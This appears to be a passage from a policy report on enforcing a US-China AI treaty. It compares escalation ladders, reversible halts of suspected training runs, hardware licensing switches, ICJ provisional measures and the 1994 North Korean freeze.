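In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite a preemptive attack, or rapid destruction during a false alarm. In the first-strike model, however, fear alone is hardly ever a reason to strike if retaliation is certain, because an attacker loses about as much as its victim. The danger returns if one side can protect its own sites first, for example by landing troops around them or secretly disabling the shut-off. If this halved its losses, that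 side would strike whenever it thought it was more likely than not to be attacked. Forethought suggests barring each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

It also raises the idea of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and avoid days of argument. But a single false alarm could then destroy much of both economies, and it would be hard to establish that the systems were reliable, because nobody could test them on real violations beforehand.

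Forethought also suggests pausing the growth of compute and letting software advance slowly. The deal would then be less dangerous if it broke down, and governments could tolerate a slower response. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and models improved this way might be harder to make safe.

### Four ladders compared

The table sets the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues beside Plan A and the two ways of suspending one's own restraint.

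| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Reciprocal non-compliance | Ending one's own pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rung | Request for an explanation | Bargaining between leaders | Breaking the same limit to the same extent | Restarting development |
| Who decides | The council on inspections and remedies, any party on force | Each government | The injured government | The injured government |
| Stated deadlines | 36 hours, 5 days and 24 hours, with none for decisions | None | None | None, though Gan's examples allow up to two months |
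| Evidence standard | "Credible" information or evidence | Detection of a violation, with no agreed level of proof | Whatever the treaty sets | None, as Gan's model treats every finding as true |
| Most severe rung | Military strike | Destruction of data centres, chip factories and robots | Collapse of the limits | Return to an open race |
| Protection if wrongly accused | A chance to explain, a say in who inspects, and review after an attack | The ability to destroy the accuser's data centres in return | The accuser can return to the limits | None |

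Other proposals from 2026 put more weight on the early rungs. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that frontier development can be limited in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right about the incentives, each government mainly needs reassurance that the other is complying, and a quick, trusted inspection would help the agreement more than a heavier penalty.

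AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests stationing inspectors alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuing access to declared chips. Inspectors could then look into an alarm at a declared site the same day, without a council vote. An undeclared building, like the one in the opening example, would still require a challenge inspection.

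None of the four ladders compensates a government for a mistaken accusation. Making the accuser pay would discourage reckless claims. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its council charge a state that abuses challenge inspections, but the larger problem there has been that states don't request them. A common fund could instead compensate the accused for idle chips and lost weeks. The accused would then have less reason to resist an inspection, and the accuser would risk less by requesting one.

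## Reversible measures while evidence is checked

An *interim measure* is a temporary, reversible restriction, such as a halt to a suspected training run, that applies while inspectors establish the facts. It keeps a violator from benefiting from the delay and does little harm to an innocent party, so a government can use it on evidence that would be far too weak to justify sanctions or an attack.

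### A two-week halt compared with a strike and with waiting

In the harder version of the opening example, the suspected run has ten days left and the inspectors need three weeks. An immediate two-week halt would move the end of the run from day 10 to day 24, three days after the inspectors finish. That margin is tight, but the governments could extend the halt if the inspectors had already found undeclared chips.

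The table compares the options on the earlier scale, where a completed violation does 100 units of harm. The figures are again invented. The 20 units for a halt against a guilty party include the risk that the violator evades it.

| Response | Cost if the accused is innocent | Cost if the accused is guilty | Average cost at 5% probability of guilt | At 30% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the inspectors | 0 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 90 |
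| Two-week halt | 5 | 20 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| Immediate strike | 300 | 10 | 285.5 | 213 | 39 |

The halt is the best of the three options when the probability of guilt is between about 6 and 97 per cent. If a halt were impossible, a strike would be the better choice from 77 per cent. So having a halt available mainly removes the case for striking on strong but imperfect evidence. If the halt were less reliable and left 60 units of harm instead of 20, a strike would become the better choice at 86 per cent.

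False alarms would also waste little computing time. The monthly tests of 200 data centres in the earlier example produced about 24 false alarms a year. If each led to a two-week halt, innocent sites would lose about 48 weeks of work in total, which is less than half a per cent of the 200 data centres' annual computing time.

A halt could also help the agreement last, because the weeks of inspection would no longer count as delay in Gan's model. This works only if the halt covers every site where the follower is making progress.

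### Four technical ways to stop a run

| Measure | What it stops | How fast | Who controls it | How to reverse it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powering chips down | All computing on those chips | Hours, once the operator agrees | The operator, with inspectors checking | Restore the power | Usable now |
| Sealing the site | Removal of chips and, less reliably, of data | Days | Guards and inspectors from both sides | Remove the seals | Usable now for hardware |
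| Limiting links between chips | Large training runs, but not most services to users | Days to weeks | The operator, with inspectors checking | Reconnect the cables | Possible soon with outside equipment, but not built into chips |
| Remote deactivation | Most computing, even if nobody can enter the building | Up to the life of a licence | The governments that sign licences | Issue a new licence | Research only |

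The speeds are rough estimates, since nobody has used any of these measures to enforce a treaty.

**Powering down** is the simplest measure. An operator can unplug a whole data centre from its main and backup supplies, which Scher and Thiergart suggest checking from outside by measuring the site's power use or taking thermal images. The operator can also unplug only the AI servers, which they suggest checking with cameras. The chips could also be taken out of their racks and stacked on a table. A reading from the electricity grid would not be enough for a large site, because a state could generate power secretly. About 130 megawatts would run 100,000 H100 chips, and some naval reactors can produce that much.

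Under Article VII of the November 2025 draft treaty, if the technical body cannot tell whether chips at a declared site are doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would have to keep checking that they stay off. This would not require anyone to allege a violation. Article IV also lets the body pause an approved training run if the model shows worrying abilities. These rules partly make up for the lack of a halt in the draft's dispute procedure, but they would not reach undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues also note that any council member can veto the body's decisions, so China or the United States could apparently overturn a halt of its own chips.

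**Sealing a site** prevents the operator from moving the evidence. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray the vehicles that left. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart think the parties could set up joint monitoring of data centre gates in less than two years, largely with existing fences and cameras.

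A trained model is much easier to smuggle out than a missile. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive or could be sent elsewhere in under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors would therefore have to cut or monitor the site's data connections as well, which would interrupt any services it provides to customers.

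**Limiting the links between chips** harms those customers less, because slow links can still carry answers to users, though not the traffic of a large training run. Article VII would let the technical body slow the links and limit how fast the chips run or how precisely they calculate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks equipment outside the chips could limit cluster size fairly soon, but calls limits built into the chips speculative.

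However, developers are learning to train models with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, so a limit on communication would still slow a large run today. But nobody has worked out how low the limit must be to prevent frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

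**Remote deactivation** would stop AI chips without anyone entering the site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an operating licence that expires, rather than a stop signal, which the chip's owner can block. A secure processor beside each AI chip would let the chip run only while its licence was valid, and governments would halt it by declining to renew the licence. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this could work even in a data centre with no internet connection, although a violator might try to forge licences.

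The speed of such a halt depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last a week, a refusal to renew takes effect after three and a half days on average and seven at most. If they last 90 days, the average wait is 45 days, and a run with ten days left would probably finish first. But with shorter licences, a technical fault or a diplomatic quarrel would also soon stop lawful work.

### Who should hold the switch

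If every government on a list must sign each chip licence, any one of them can shut down a rival's chips by refusing. Requiring only one signature prevents this, because the chips then shut down only if all the governments refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the single-signature rule as a protection against abuse.

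Neither rule works well between the United States and China. If one signature were enough, China could license its own suspected run and prevent the halt. If both had to sign, the United States could stop the run, but each country could also stop much of the other's AI industry at any time. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less explosive form of MAIM. Requiring signatures from a majority of, say, five governments might be a workable compromise if the two countries would accept being outvoted.

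A guaranteed minimum of computing power would make any of these rules less dangerous. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips without a licence could still run in small groups or provide services that the governments had already approved as safe. A wrongful halt would then stop the accused country from developing new models but wouldn't disable its hospitals or banks.

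None of this hardware is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, then four more years for them to spread widely, so if work started now, they would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years of completing the design, if governments had already tracked the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes research on licensing hardware as early-stage, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a flaw in the security circuits could block legitimate use.

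Current American proposals focus on locating chips rather than stopping them from running. Congress is considering three chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could do this, although its trade association had called the idea potentially infeasible.

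Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticizes the bill, points out that officials would still have to study whether one is needed. If American companies and legislators are this wary of a switch that Americans would control, they would be much warier of one that China could use.

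### Provisional measures in international law

Courts have long ordered parties to keep things as they are while a case continues. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, can issue such orders, called *provisional measures*, under Article 41 of its statute to protect the rights of either side until it gives judgment.

The court can order measures without proof that anyone broke the law. It must appear to have jurisdiction, the rights that the applicant claims must be plausible, and the requested measures must protect those rights. The matter must also be urgent, meaning that irreparable harm could occur before the final decision. A request about the undeclared site could meet this test, because the accuser would have a plausible right under the treaty and a completed model might be impossible to undo. But the court would have to accept that the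 satellite images and the engineer's report showed a real risk.

| Case | What the court ordered | Time from request to order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia v. France, 1973 | France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia | 44 days | France continued testing in the atmosphere |
| United States v. Iran, 1979 | Iran to release the American hostages | 16 days | Iran held most of them for another 13 months |
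| Burkina Faso and Mali, 1986 | Both to observe a ceasefire and withdraw troops | About a week | Both withdrew |
| Germany v. United States, 1999 | The United States to do all it could to delay an execution | 1 day | Arizona executed the prisoner the same day |
| Mexico v. United States, 2003 | The United States not to execute three prisoners | 27 days | None of the three died before the judgment |
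| Ukraine v. Russia, 2022 | Russia to suspend its military operations | 18 days | Russia continued the war |

Four of these six orders would have come too late for a run with ten days left. The German case shows that the court can act within a day, but it could not make Arizona wait. In 2001 the court ruled that its provisional measures are legally binding, which settled a long argument among lawyers. Russia still ignored the 2022 order.

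The table covers only selected cases, so it doesn't show how often states comply. They seem readier to comply when the order requires little of them or binds both sides, as it did in Burkina Faso and Mali. A two-week halt would be a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a war, which is some reason for optimism, but a government close to a decisive advantage in AI might still consider it a large one.

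The United States and China do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so an AI treaty would need a clause giving the court authority. Either country could also veto Security Council enforcement of its orders. A standing panel that understood the technology and could rule within a day or two would work better. It could use the court's test, which is based on what would happen during the delay rather than on who is guilty.

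### The North Korean freeze of 1994

The longest trial of a technical halt began in October 1994, when the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its working reactor at Yongbyon, its plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, a fuel factory, and two larger reactors under construction. In return, it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to producing bomb material.

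IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze the next month. They stayed at Yongbyon and used seals and cameras to check that nobody restarted the equipment. About 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, went into sealed canisters.

The freeze held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two reactors it had under construction, which by American estimates could eventually have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The freeze also survived a false alarm in 1998, when American officials suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri housed a secret reactor. A team visited in May 1999, after months of talks and an American promise of food aid, and found empty tunnels.

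But inspectors at Yongbyon could not see that North Korea had also been acquiring equipment to enrich uranium. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea and said that it had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which it later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. By the end of December North Korea had removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and it soon began extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods.

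The enrichment programme was one of several causes. The promised power reactors were years late, and relations had worsened under President George W. Bush. American intelligence agencies were also unsure how far enrichment had gone. North Korea did not show visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant until 2010, when it said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges.

Critics of the freeze are right that North Korea was paid for stopping one programme while it pursued another, but cutting off the oil ended the restraint on plutonium without stopping the second programme. An enforcer that found a hidden data centre would face the same choice about the sites it had already halted. It would usually do better to keep those halts in place and deal with the new site separately, although it would be hard to justify continuing to give benefits to a government that had just cheated.

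The freeze was also easy for North Korea to reverse, because the reactor and the rods had stayed in the country. An AI developer that kept its halted chips and a saved copy of the model could resume just as easily. That risk can be acceptable during a short halt, but a long one should include moving the most dangerous material out of reach. For AI, that might mean removing some of the chips.

### How a halt can fail, and possible remedies

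| Failure | Possible remedy | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| The work continues at an undeclared site | Track all chips and refuse licences to missing ones | Not for AI chips |
| The violator copies the model before the halt | Encrypt models so that they run only on approved chips | Not against a determined state |
| The accused refuses | Presume a violation, or accept a shutdown that can be checked from outside | The presumption, in nuclear disputes |
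| A rival makes false accusations to cause delay | Matching halt by the accuser | No |
| An innocent party bears the cost | Compensation | Yes, in other areas of law |
| The halt becomes permanent | Expiry date | Yes in law, but not in AI hardware |

Refusing licences to missing chips would make hidden sites less useful, but only if those chips contained the licensing hardware, which millions of existing chips lack. Until somebody replaces or retrofits them, finding a hidden site depends on informants and intelligence, as it did in North Korea.

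Copying a model defeats a halt only if the violator has enough chips somewhere else. Suppose a run has ten days left on 10,000 chips. A hidden site with 1,000 similar chips would need at least 100 days to finish it, so the halt would still delay it by three months. But if the model is already good enough to use, the halt has come too late.

A government that kept inspectors out to protect military secrets would have less excuse for refusing to cut the site's power, since satellites with thermal cameras could help confirm from outside that the site had cooled. A treaty could let governments cut the power instead of admitting inspectors immediately, and treat refusing to do either as a violation. An innocent government could then show good faith, though treating refusal as a violation did not by itself get inspectors into North Korea's waste site in 1993.

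Expiry dates protect the accused, but they can also help a violator. Under Article III of the draft treaty, urgent changes to the training limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. If halts worked the same way and the accused had a veto, the accused could obstruct inspectors for 30 days and then resume the halted work. One solution is to stop counting the days whenever the accused denies access. Aarne and Petrie suggest a different rule for updates to chips' built-in restrictions. Each update would expire after perhaps three months unless a majority of governments extended it.

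False accusations could be a serious problem because a halt is easy to justify. If each of the 20 challenge inspections a year in the draft treaty halted the same leading project for two weeks, that project would be idle for 40 weeks of the year. A matching halt, in which the accuser stops a similar share of its own computing for as long as the accused is idle, would remove most of the incentive to make false accusations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes hardware that could make a commitment to a matching halt binding. Each side would commit its chips to a restriction for a fixed period. The two sides would take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither had to commit all of its chips first.

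Matching would also discourage honest accusations, and governments have already been reluctant to request challenge inspections of chemical plants. The treaty could require matching only after the first one or two halts triggered by an accuser in a year had turned up nothing.

Compensation has better precedents. English courts usually require anyone who wants an interim injunction to promise to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves unjustified. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship's owner is entitled to compensation if a navy boards the ship on unfounded suspicion and the ship has done nothing to justify that suspicion. Compensation for a small AI site would be modest. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost about $310 million. If they last four years, two idle weeks use up about $3 million of their value, not counting staff, buildings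 and lost business.

Money would compensate a company more easily than a government that feared falling behind in the AI race. Only a matching halt by its rival would restore that government's relative position, because both would then have lost the same two weeks.
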